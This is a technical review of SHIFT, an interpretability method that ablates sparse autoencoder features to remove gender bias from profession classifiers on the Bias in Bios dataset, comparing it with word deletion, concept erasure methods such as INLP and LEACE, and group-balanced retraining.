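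The ablation may also have removed useful information along with gender. It left only 3 features in the Gemma circuit, compared with 12 in the Pythia circuit, although SAE errors and features below the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit still contributed in both models. Without a run that adjusts only the classifier's constant, we can't tell how much of the damage came from its decision threshold and how much from its weights.

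Marks and colleagues chose the probe's layer differently in the two models, which matters when comparing the results. In Pythia, they chose it by the probe's accuracy on held-back ambiguous data, as a real developer would have to. In Gemma, many layers did equally well by that standard, so they used the balanced set to find the layer where the original probe generalised worst, layer 22, to leave the most room for improvement. They didn't tune SHIFT itself on the balanced set. Choosing layer 22 makes the Gemma improvement look larger than it would on a typical layer, but it doesn't explain how SHIFT reached the oracle's accuracy.

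The Gemma experiment also used no SAE for the embeddings, because the available ones were experimental and had only about 4,000 features. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* attributes most of the improvement on Pythia to the few features directly after the embedding layer. The Gemma result is therefore some evidence that SHIFT can work without them.

### What the random features and neurons rule out

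Ablating features might make a classifier less biased simply by disturbing the network, whichever features are chosen. To test this, Marks and colleagues ablated the same number of SAE features as in SHIFT, but chose them at random. On both models, every accuracy stayed within half a point of the original.

This is a fairly easy test to pass, because most of the random features were probably inactive before they were ablated. They apparently came from the whole dictionary, since 55 drawn at random from the 67 features in the Pythia circuit would have included at least 43 of those that SHIFT ablates. When Marks and colleagues ran their Pythia SAEs on a batch of 512 tokens, only 12% to 45% of the features in each SAE were active at all, and a typical biography is much shorter than 512 tokens.

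The random control shows that SHIFT has to find features that matter to the classifier. It provides much less evidence about the second step, in which a person decides which of those features are irrelevant to the task. A more demanding control would ablate the entire circuit, including the features the person wanted to keep, but Marks and colleagues don't report such a run. On Gemma it would ablate only 3 more features, so the human judgments may have made little difference there.

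The neuron skyline tests whether SAEs are needed at all. Marks and colleagues first tried SHIFT with neurons in place of features, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons. They then used the gender labels of the balanced set to find and ablate the 55 neurons in Pythia, or 43 in Gemma, that contributed most to the classifier's gender accuracy. Although this method used information that SHIFT doesn't, it did much worse. On Pythia, the classifier still got 98.7% of the stereotypical biographies right and only 52.3% of the others. On Gemma, the classifier became slightly more biased, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 18.2% to 5.6%.

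Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the neurons most involved in gender are also useful for recognising professions, as one would expect if neurons are polysemantic. The result shows that ablating the same number of well-chosen neurons doesn't work as well, but it doesn't rule out every neuron-based method, because ablating equal numbers of neurons and features isn't necessarily an equally strong intervention. The neuron skyline also had no retraining step, so the fair comparison is with SHIFT before retraining. On Gemma, that comparison reduces SHIFT's lead in profession accuracy from 29.9 points to 10.9.

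A similar test used gender labels instead of human judgment to choose which SAE features to ablate, and profession accuracy was about the same. Concept bottleneck probing, which relies on a list of task-related keywords, reached 90.2% on Gemma, well above SHIFT without retraining and somewhat below SHIFT with retraining.

### A second team and a larger model

Yin and colleagues used SHIFT as the main point of comparison for CircuitLasso, their regression-based method, and extended the test to Gemma-2-9B. Their results for the two Gemma models are:

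| Method | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma-2-9B: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 51.6 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 52.4 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 | 52.8 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
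| Oracle | 95.1 | 50.2 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

The Gemma-2-2B figures look like a real replication, since they differ from those of Marks and colleagues in nearly every entry but show the same pattern. Ablation alone brings gender accuracy close to 50% without making the classifier good at professions, and retraining brings it to within a point of the oracle. Yin and colleagues list 65 selected features for SHIFT on this model, more than Marks and colleagues had in their whole circuit, so the result evidently doesn't depend on one particular list of features.

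The original classifiers in the two Gemma-2-2B experiments have similar overall accuracy on the counter-stereotypical half (male nurses and female professors), at 35.8% and 40.1%. But the first gets about 18% of one group and 53% of the other right, while the second gets about 4% and 76%. Two probes trained in much the same way thus had very different accuracies on the same groups, which fits the idea that the ambiguous set does little to determine the threshold.

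On Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT with retraining reached 96.0% for profession, slightly above the oracle's 95.7%, but ablation alone reached only 77.1%. Ablation without retraining has therefore done well on Pythia-70M and poorly on both larger models. On this evidence, a developer should plan to retrain, although Marks and colleagues describe that step as optional.

When both methods include retraining, CircuitLasso's profession accuracy is 0.9 points higher than SHIFT's on each Gemma model. Yin and colleagues attribute this small advantage to more precise manipulation of the SAE features rather than to their method of finding circuits.

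Their Pythia-70M results add less. All twelve accuracies for the original classifier, concept bottleneck probing, SHIFT and SHIFT with retraining are identical to those in Marks and colleagues' paper. The oracle's accuracies differ only for the worst group, at 91.4% instead of 91.9%. But Yin and colleagues list 49 selected features for SHIFT on Pythia, which matches neither the size of Marks and colleagues' circuit nor the number of features Marks and colleagues ablated. A new run with a different set of features is unlikely to reproduce every figure to a tenth of a point, so Yin and colleagues probably copied the accuracies from the earlier paper and took the feature count and running time from a run of their own. Their 94.2% for CircuitLasso with retraining on Pythia is new, but the 93.1% they compare it with is probably not a second measurement of SHIFT.

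Some of the reported accuracies are also inconsistent with each other. For CircuitLasso without retraining on Pythia, Yin and colleagues report 90.5% for profession, 50.1% for gender and 75.8% for the worst group. By the equations above, each half of the test set then has an average accuracy of about 90.5%. If one group in a half is at 75.8%, the other would have to be at 105%. CircuitLasso on Gemma-2-2B has the same problem, since the missing group would need at least 103%.

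A change of definition might be responsible. Yin and colleagues describe gender accuracy as how well gender can be predicted from the classifier's representation, which differs from how often the classifier's answers match gender. If they measured CircuitLasso that way, the equations don't apply to it, but its gender figures can't be compared with the SHIFT figures from the earlier paper.

Marks and colleagues' figures aren't fully consistent either. Their retrained Gemma classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%, but the counter-stereotypical groups average 92.6%, and the worst group can't score above an average of groups. A mismatch that small could arise if they measured the groups on slightly different samples. The mismatch is larger in the Pythia test where they used gender labels to choose the features. The reported worst-group accuracy is 62.9%, while the other two columns imply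 at least 68.4%. The worst-group figures are therefore less reliable than the profession figures, and a difference of a few points in worst-group accuracy between two methods shouldn't carry much weight.

### SAEs trained further on biographies

SHIFT can only remove a cue that the SAE represents. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) looked at how SHIFT's results depend on how well the SAE suits the task. They made specialised SAEs by further training general-purpose ones on text from one domain. For the profession task, they used five biographies as search queries to retrieve 8 million tokens of related text from the Pile, then trained each of the Pythia-70M SAEs on it for one pass.

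| SAE used for SHIFT | Before retraining: profession | Gender | Worst group | After retraining: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 51.9 | 89.5 |
| General, cut to one eighth | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, cut to one eighth | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 | 93.2 | 52.1 | 88.5 |

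The paper's headline result is a 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy before retraining, from 76.0% to 88.5%. This is not a clean comparison, because the results for the general SAE are identical to Marks and colleagues' SHIFT results. The results for the original classifier, concept bottleneck probing, the neuron skyline and the oracle also match theirs, for a total of 18 identical figures in six rows.

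Muhamed and colleagues, however, describe a different procedure. They selected features automatically, using the gender labels of the balanced set instead of human judgment. They tried ablating between 1 and 200 features and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. They describe a similar search over 1 to 200 neurons for the neuron skyline, yet report exactly the accuracies that Marks and colleagues obtained with 55 neurons. These searches would be very unlikely to reproduce the earlier figures by chance.

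If the figures for the general SAE come from the earlier paper, the headline comparison is between features that people chose without gender labels and features chosen using those labels. Some of the gain could then come from the labels and the search instead of the specialised SAE. The worst-group accuracy of 88.5% is also inconsistent with the other figures in its row. A profession accuracy of 90.2% and a gender accuracy of 53.4% imply an average of 86.8% for the counter-stereotypical groups, and the worst group can't do better than that average. After retraining, the specialised SAE's advantage shrinks to 0.3 points in profession accuracy and 0.5 points in worst-group accuracy.

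The experiment with smaller SAEs is more informative because none of its figures appear in the earlier paper. Muhamed and colleagues kept only the first 4,096 of the general SAE's 32,768 features, to imitate an SAE that has missed many of the features important to a domain. SHIFT then removed far less of the bias. Retraining did not help, and the final classifier correctly classified 98.8% of the stereotypical biographies and 61.2% of the others. When they further trained an SAE of the same reduced size on the retrieved text, SHIFT with retraining reached 93.2% accuracy, as good as with the full general SAE.

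The success of retraining after ablation can therefore depend on which features the SAE contains. In this experiment, having suitable features mattered more than having many, and the SAE learned its features from text without gender or profession labels.

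## Would deleting gendered words have done as well?

SHIFT with retraining was about as accurate as a probe trained on balanced data, but it needed SAEs, attribution scores and a person to read 67 features. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too easy to justify that effort, because SHIFT would have scored well even if the SAEs had only detected particular words. The author tested this on Pythia-70M by ablating fewer features, and then by deleting gendered words from the biographies without using an SAE.

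### Ablating only the features closest to the words

The post compares ablating the 10 embedding features on Marks and colleagues' list with ablating the other 45. Embedding features depend only on the token, not on the words around it. The rows for no ablation and for all 55 features are Marks and colleagues' results before retraining.

| Features ablated | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
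| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| 45 other features | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |

Ablating the 10 embedding features alone gives about nine tenths of the full gain in profession accuracy, and ablating the other 45 alone gives more than four fifths, so their effects largely overlap. This makes sense if both sets act on the same information. The embedding represents "she" and later layers receive that information, so ablating features at either stage removes much of it. It is therefore a little strong to say that SHIFT "relies on" the embedding features, although ablating them gives clearly better results in the worst group than ablating the other 45, with less than a quarter as many features.

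Karvonen and colleagues had already made a similar comparison, using different sets of SAEs to remove gender from a Pythia-70M probe that distinguishes nurses from professors. "Standard" here means the older SAE design that Marks and colleagues used for Pythia.

| SAEs used | Number of SAEs | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59% |
| Standard, embedding and layers 0–4 | 16 | 88% |
| Standard, embedding only | 1 | 86% |
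| Standard, layers 0–4 | 15 | 84% |
| Standard, layers 3–4 | 6 | 81% |
| Standard, layers 3–4, residual stream only | 2 | 79% |
| TopK, layer 4, residual stream only | 1 | 90% |

Among the standard SAEs, the one on the embedding does nearly as well as all 16 together, and accuracy falls as the ablation moves to later layers. But the TopK SAE gave the best accuracy, even though it is in the layer the probe reads, after several layers that could move information between tokens. So ablating embedding features is enough for a good result, but not necessary.

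This doesn't show that the TopK features represent anything more abstract than words, because a feature in a late layer can still be active mainly on "she". The 90% may also be better than typical, since Karvonen and colleagues trained many SAEs and the best of them reached 91% on this pair of professions.

### Deleting the words

For the second experiment, the post's author deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies, then trained a probe on male professors and female nurses as before. On layer 1 of Pythia-70M, this probe reached 93.7% accuracy on unbiased data and 89.2% in the worst group. SHIFT with retraining is the fair comparison because it also trains the probe after removing the cue. It reached 93.1% and 89.0%, so deleting a short list of words worked just as well.

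Word deletion compares less well with SHIFT when both methods use the same layer. On layer 4, where Marks and colleagues trained their probe, word deletion reached only 86.5% accuracy, 6.6 points below SHIFT with retraining. Marks and colleagues chose layer 4 without using balanced data, but the post doesn't explain why it used layer 1 for word deletion. If the author chose layer 1 for its accuracy on balanced data, that gave word deletion an advantage over SHIFT.

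Word deletion might do worse in a later layer because it damages the sentences. *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023) raises this concern about BERT, an older language model that is sensitive to sentence structure as well as vocabulary. The researchers therefore replaced words instead of removing them, changing every first name to Camille and giving all the biographies the pronouns and titles of a single gender. The same change might raise the layer 4 result for Pythia, but the post doesn't test it.

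Another possible reason is that some of the cue remains after the deletion. One biography quoted in the post describes a nurse at a burn treatment centre. Without its pronouns, it still contains the name Alison and the phrase "the mother of two". Later layers may combine such hints into a clearer representation of gender, which the probe could then use.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how much gender information remains after a slightly more thorough deletion. They removed first names and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms", then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations. A classifier based on word occurrence was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The most predictive words were "women", "husband", "mother",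 "woman" and "female". These could be deleted too, but De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender wouldn't be feasible.

On the full dataset of 28 occupations, word deletion also leaves much of the bias in place. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies with and without gendered words. For each occupation, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men that the model classified correctly. Deleting the words reduced the correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation only from 0.76 to 0.70.

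Deleting gendered words probably works unusually well for nurses and professors. Few biographies mention a husband, but most presumably mention patients and hospitals, or research and universities. Once the pronouns are gone, profession is much easier to read from the text than gender, so the probe learns profession even though either would still fit the training data. I expect deletion to do worse on physicians and surgeons, whose biographies share more vocabulary.

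Developers also have to keep deleting gendered words from the classifier's inputs after training. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a neural network on biographies without gendered words and then tested it on intact ones. The network gave a lot of weight to "she", even though the word was absent from the training biographies. They attribute this to the word embeddings it used as input, which let a network transfer what it has learned about one word to related words.

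### Why averaging makes the task easy

Because the probes read an average over all the tokens in a biography, a probe at the embedding layer is little more than a word counter. Let eₖ be the embedding of token k, nₖ the number of times it appears, and T the length of the biography in tokens. With weights w and constant c, the probe's score is

score = Σₖ (nₖ / T)(w · eₖ) + c

Each token has a fixed value, w · eₖ, and the score is the average of these values plus a constant, so word order doesn't affect it. If "she" has a value of 9 and appears four times in a biography of 72 tokens, it adds 4 × 9 / 72 = 0.5 to the score.

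Deleting "she" removes that 0.5. Ablating an embedding feature that is active only on "she" removes most of it too, provided the feature accounts for most of the word's value. The operations differ in that deletion also shortens the text, while ablation leaves behind the SAE error and any other features active on the word. But only about three features are active on an average token in Marks and colleagues' embedding SAE, so a few ablations can remove most of what a pronoun contributes. At this layer, SHIFT is close to deleting words but takes more work.

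In later layers, each activation vector also depends on context but still carries a lot of information about its own token. Averaging the vectors combines this information across the whole biography, so the model doesn't have to. A probe that read only the last token's vector would depend much more on what the model had combined from the whole text.

The post's author also trained probes directly on the embeddings of another model, without its later layers. After word deletion, a probe trained on the biased data reached 92.7% on unbiased data, while a probe trained on unbiased data with no words deleted reached 89%. Both figures come from a single random seed, and Pythia's own embeddings worked less well, but the results still show that the task hardly needs a language model.

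### What the criticism leaves standing

SHIFT could have failed on this task, because retraining might have brought the bias back. A commenter on the post therefore distinguishes between whether a method works as intended and whether it outperforms simpler ones. SHIFT did work as intended, but deleting gendered words showed that a simpler method could do the same. The post's author likewise writes that the results show Bias in Bios is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

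Marks accepted the result in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025). The SHIFT paper had compared SHIFT with concept bottleneck probing because its authors could think of no other reasonable alternative that followed the rules of the task. Marks points out that SHIFT might fail on the same tasks as word deletion, so failure on those tasks isn't a reason to dismiss deletion alone. Until someone finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds, he worries that SHIFT is just "fancy token deletion".

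He draws a comparison with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. They looked convincing until researchers applied one technique to an untrained network and got results that looked just as good. The maps had apparently been picking out edges in the image, which requires no understanding of the network.

Word deletion is a fair competitor to SHIFT under the rules Marks and colleagues set, because it uses no gender labels. They also concede that other methods would outperform SHIFT if developers could create new data, such as synthetic examples that separate gender from profession.

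### Did the inspectors know the cue?

To delete gendered words, a developer has to know that gender is the problem. SHIFT doesn't require this in principle, which the commenter considers a minor advantage. But Marks and colleagues built the ambiguous set around gender and inspected the features themselves, so their experiment tests the removal of a known cue, as word deletion would.

An inspector who hadn't known about the gender cue would probably still have noticed it, since many features in the circuit respond to pronouns and names. But listing the words that best distinguish the two classes is much simpler and would probably have revealed it too. In the ambiguous set, "she" is common in one class and rare in the other, so it should be near the top of any such list.

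Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than those built directly on the model's activations. In another evaluation, which covered 500 concepts, SAEs were worse at detecting the concepts than logistic regression, prompting and two other methods. The successes they describe involve questions whose answer nobody specified beforehand, such as which concepts predict how many readers a headline attracts. They also suggest using SAEs to discover spurious correlations in existing models.

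If they are right, the profession experiment tested SHIFT on a task where SAEs are least useful. A better experiment would give the feature list to people who know the intended task but not the cue, and give another group the same time to find the cue by reading examples and comparing word counts.

### A cue that no word list captures

A harder test needs a cue that depends on how words combine. The post suggests trying SHIFT on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, so that they favour sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) less. Suppose a classifier should recognise correct answers, but every correct answer in its training data also agrees with the user's stated opinion. The answer "Canberra" agrees with a user who thinks Canberra is the capital of Australia and contradicts one who thinks it's Sydney. The cue is the match between opinion and answer,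 so no word signals agreement on its own.

A probe on averaged embeddings can't represent such a match in general, because each token adds a fixed amount to its score regardless of the other tokens. Researchers could use this to screen a proposed test by checking that a probe on the embeddings can't detect the cue but a probe on a later layer easily can.

They would still have to try other ways of editing the text. If the user's opinion always comes in a separate sentence, deleting that sentence removes the cue without an SAE. The commenter proposes a less demanding next step with Amazon reviews, where the two properties are product type and whether the review is positive. Words such as "great" and "terrible" reveal much of a review's sentiment, so word deletion could be a strong competitor there too.

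## How does it compare with methods that are given labels for the cue?

Labels for the cue let an algorithm search the activations for it, even when no list of words captures it. Two families of methods use these labels. Concept erasure changes the activations so that a classifier can't predict the cue, here gender, from them. Balanced retraining instead changes how much each training example counts. Both need disambiguating data, in which gender doesn't perfectly predict profession.

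### Removing one direction at a time

The first attempts at erasure removed directions that people had chosen, such as the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used trained classifiers to find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict gender from the activations.
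2. Remove the direction w from every activation vector, so that x becomes x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w.

After the second step, w · x is zero for every text, so that classifier can no longer predict gender. The vectors for which w · x = 0 form the nullspace of w. A newly trained classifier can usually still predict gender using some other direction, so the loop continues until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

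The learned directions removed far more gender information than the directions people chose. In a test on word embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions based on pairs such as "she" and "he", and a linear classifier could still sort male-leaning from female-leaning words with 80.7% accuracy. When they removed ten learned directions instead, its accuracy was 54.4%. They conclude that embeddings encode gender in many subtle ways that people find hard to imagine.

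INLP also did better than word deletion on the full set of 28 professions. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns, the correlation between a profession's gender gap and its share of women was still 0.71 with word embeddings as input. INLP reduced this correlation from 0.896 to 0.425 without deleting any words.

The drawback is that this method removes many directions, each of which may also carry information about professions. For BERT's activations, which have 768 entries, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 gender classifiers in sequence and removed one direction for each.

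### Getting down to one direction

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, explained why INLP can remove more than it needs to. The direction that best predicts gender is generally not the direction whose removal does most to prevent prediction. They therefore searched for the second kind directly, by solving

min over θ, max over P, of the loss in predicting gender from θ · Px

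Here θ holds the weights of a gender predictor, and P is a projection that removes a fixed number of directions. The optimization adjusts θ to lower the loss and P to raise it. For linear regression, this problem has an exact solution that removes a single direction, the covariance between the activations and the gender label. No formula for the solution is known for logistic regression, so the R-LACE method relaxes the set of allowed projections and alternates gradient steps on θ and P.

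Another paper from the same year, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), proposed a simpler method, which subtracts the average male vector from the average female vector and projects out the difference. This single projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one projection is enough. Let δ be the mean activation of the women's biographies minus that of the men's. Their theorem concerns convex losses, which include the loss used in logistic regression:

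No linear predictor of gender achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction if and only if δ = 0.

For the "if" half, we can take any linear predictor and replace each text's score with the average score for its gender. With a convex loss, this can't raise the average loss. A group's average score is the predictor's score for the group's mean activation, so when δ = 0 every text gets the same score. The original predictor was therefore no better than a constant. For the "only if" half, we can start from the best constant prediction in logistic regression and add a tiny weight in the direction of δ. When δ isn't zero, this raises women's scores relative to men's on average, and the loss falls.

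To reach δ = 0 with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations, LEACE uses a closed formula. For a cue with two values it simplifies to

r(x) = x − g(x) δ, with g(x) = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where μ is the mean of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The number g(x) is a gender score, scaled so that the women's average is exactly 1 higher than the men's. LEACE moves each text back along δ by its score, which brings the two means together. Once developers have fitted δ, Σ and μ on labelled examples, they can apply the formula to new texts without knowing anyone's gender.

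The theorem is about loss, not accuracy. Suppose an activation is a single number that is 0 for every man, 1 for two thirds of the women and −2 for the remaining third. The mean is 0 for both groups, so logistic regression can't get a lower loss than a constant prediction. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies all of the men and two thirds of the women correctly.

### Why erasure fails on the ambiguous set

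Belrose and colleagues give a two-dimensional example that fits the four gender-profession groups well. Let the first number in each vector be 1 for nurses and −1 for professors. Let the second be the first plus a gender term, which is 1 for women and −1 for men.

| Group | Original vector | After LEACE fitted on all four groups | After LEACE fitted on the ambiguous set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
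| Male nurses | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.8, −0.4) |
| Female professors | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.8, 0.4) |
| Male professors | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

When all four groups are the same size, δ is (0, 2) and the gender score is half the difference between the second number and the first. LEACE then gives men and women in the same profession identical vectors and keeps the two professions distinct. Setting the second number to zero would also erase gender, but the mean squared change would be twice as large. After LEACE, a probe trained only on the vectors of female nurses and male professors would classify all four groups correctly.

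The last column shows the case where the developer has only the ambiguous set. Both training groups end up at (0, 0), so the probe can't learn to tell them apart. Male nurses and female professors still have distinct vectors, but neither group is in the training data.

This failure occurs whatever numbers are chosen. In the ambiguous set every woman is a nurse and every man a professor, so the gender and profession labels are identical. When LEACE makes the gender means equal, it also makes the profession means equal, and by the theorem no linear predictor of profession can then beat a constant on that data. INLP fails for the same reason, since its first "gender classifier" is the biased profession classifier. A perfect nonlinear eraser would fail too, because removing all information about gender in this set also removes all information about profession.

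Erasing gender separately within each profession doesn't help either. All the nurses in the ambiguous set are women, so the method can't measure a difference between male and female nurses and has nothing to remove.

Outside data solves the problem, even if it includes no nurses or professors. A developer could fit the eraser on biographies of physicians and teachers with gender labels, apply it to the ambiguous set, and train the profession probe on the result. Erasure is probably most useful here, because a developer who already has labelled male nurses and female professors can add them to the training data instead. However, gender may be represented somewhat differently in the activations for other professions, and the theorem covers only the data used to fit the eraser. Any gender information that survives would still predict the training labels perfectly, so a retrained probe could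 learn to use it.

### When gender and profession only partly coincide

Most real datasets are less extreme than the ambiguous set, but erasure can still have a cost. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and that within each gender a probe scores nurses 1 point higher than professors on average. If gender had no effect of its own, women would average 0.6 points more than men, simply because more of them are nurses. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal. Women must therefore score 0.6 points lower than men in the same profession. If male professors average 0, the averages become

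- 1 for male nurses
- 0.4 for female nurses
- 0 for male professors
- −0.6 for female professors

The gap between female nurses and male professors, who make up most of the data, has shrunk from 1 point to 0.4. It disappears in the ambiguous set, where all of the women and none of the men are nurses.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved the general result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If the cue and the task are associated, an eraser that equalises the cue's overall means must either destroy the linear information about the task or leave the cue linearly readable within at least one task class. They study privacy rather than debiasing. For example, a hospital might want to share activations computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have a chest tube. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with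 11% of the images without one.

After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who tried to detect them across all patients did worse than one who knew only the diagnosis. He and colleagues therefore changed LEACE to remove the difference in means within each diagnosis. This version, TC-LEACE, recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier for the diagnosis had lost under LEACE, and tubes remained about as detectable within each diagnosis. TC-LEACE needs labelled examples of every combination of cue and task label.

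Ravfogel and colleagues had already measured how INLP harms a classifier more as the association between the cue and the label gets stronger. They trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of tweets and varied the share of positive tweets written in African American English, choosing the share of negative tweets so that the two added up to 100%. The gap here is the difference between the two groups of writers in how often the classifier recognises a given sentiment.

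| Share in the positive class | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | Gap before | Gap after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Part of the lost accuracy did not reflect skill at classifying sentiment. The original classifier scores higher as the imbalance grows, presumably because the test data have the same imbalance and dialect helps it guess the sentiment. But at 70% and 80%, INLP leaves the classifier well below the 0.76 accuracy that the original reached on balanced data, so it evidently also removed useful information about sentiment.

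### Gender that linear methods miss

LEACE and INLP prevent only linear classifiers from recovering the cue. After 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, a linear classifier could only guess at gender, but a small neural network still recovered it with 85% accuracy. This doesn't affect a linear profession probe that reads the erased layer directly, but it matters if the erased activations pass through more layers of a language model, which can convert the remaining nonlinear information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Belrose and colleagues address this by fitting LEACE at the first layer, running the model on the erased activations, fitting LEACE again at the next layer, and continuing through the last layer.

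They doubted that anyone could hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations. Recent work has made progress against the classifiers that researchers test. *MANCE* (2026) reports that after LEACE and a covariance-matching step, a nonlinear probe could still predict gender at 14.8 percentage points above the floor. The paper's own method cut this gap to 1.0 point.

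The best recent results on Bias in Bios come from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026). Its method reduces gender accuracy to about 56%, roughly the level of guessing, while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with about 56% and 61% for the two versions of Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method. On activations from a LLaMA model, the new method keeps profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy is also higher, at about 63%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the same tradeoff, in which removing more dimensions hides gender better but leaves less information for the task.

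### Retraining on balanced data

The second family of methods leaves gender in the activations but makes it a poor predictor of profession. Suppose a training set has 950 male professors, 50 female professors, 950 female nurses and 50 male nurses. A classifier that uses only gender is right 95% of the time, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to use anything else.

Group balancing gives each of the four groups the same total weight:

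loss = ¼ (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄)

where each L is the average loss in one group. A female professor then counts 19 times as much as a male one, and the accuracy of the gender-only classifier, weighted in the same way, drops to 50%. The developer can get a similar effect by keeping only 50 biographies from each group. Idrissi and colleagues showed in 2022 that balancing this simple competes well with more elaborate methods.

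Worst-group optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020 as Group DRO, replaces the average with a maximum:

loss = max (L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it during training when that group's loss is high. The gender-only classifier gets every female professor and male nurse wrong, so those groups quickly dominate the weighted loss.

In 2023 Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network that relies on a spurious cue may still represent the intended one, so retraining only its last layer on a small balanced set is often enough to reduce that reliance. SHIFT's retraining step also changes only the last layer, but it uses the ambiguous set instead of a balanced one.

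None of the three methods can run on the ambiguous set, because two of the groups are empty and have no loss to average, maximise or reweight.

Recent papers still use these ideas. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) compares its method on image classification with Group DRO and several newer methods that also use group labels. It takes the results of competing methods from the original papers where it can, so the comparison isn't a controlled ranking. *UNMASK* (2026) keeps group balancing but automates the grouping. It expresses each discovered cue in a text classifier as a logical rule, splits the examples by whether the rule holds and by their label, and cuts the groups to equal size. This saves the work of labelling the cue, but balancing still requires every group to contain some examples.

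### How do the results compare?

The original SHIFT experiment includes a direct comparison with last-layer retraining, because its oracle, a probe trained on balanced data, is essentially that method with plenty of balanced examples. SHIFT with retraining came close to the oracle on both models. The experiment doesn't show how few balanced examples would have been enough. If a probe trained on a hundred labelled biographies did as well as SHIFT, many developers would prefer to collect the biographies.

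There appears to be no comparison between SAE feature ablation and erasure methods. Marks and colleagues do not include LEACE, R-LACE or INLP in their results table, and neither Yin and colleagues nor Muhamed and colleagues added any of them in their later experiments. Karvonen and colleagues discuss the erasure literature but compare SAEs only with each other, because their aim was to evaluate SAEs rather than to improve on erasure.

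The published results allow only a rough comparison across studies. The INLP and LEACE papers report the root mean square of the gender gaps across professions. For SHIFT, the published accuracies give a lower bound on this value, equal to twice the gender accuracy, minus one.

| Method | Activations | Profession accuracy before | Profession accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
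| INLP | BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | BERT | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | BERT | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |
| SHIFT with retraining | Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 93.1% | at least 0.75 | at least 0.04 |
| SHIFT with retraining | Gemma-2-2B | 67.7% | 95.0% | at least 0.64 | at least 0.05 |

SHIFT has the largest improvement, but it also had the most room to improve, because its classifiers were trained on the ambiguous set. The erasure experiments used the whole dataset, where the link between gender and profession is weaker and the same in training and testing, so removing gender information lowers accuracy. Their classifiers also had to distinguish 28 professions instead of two.

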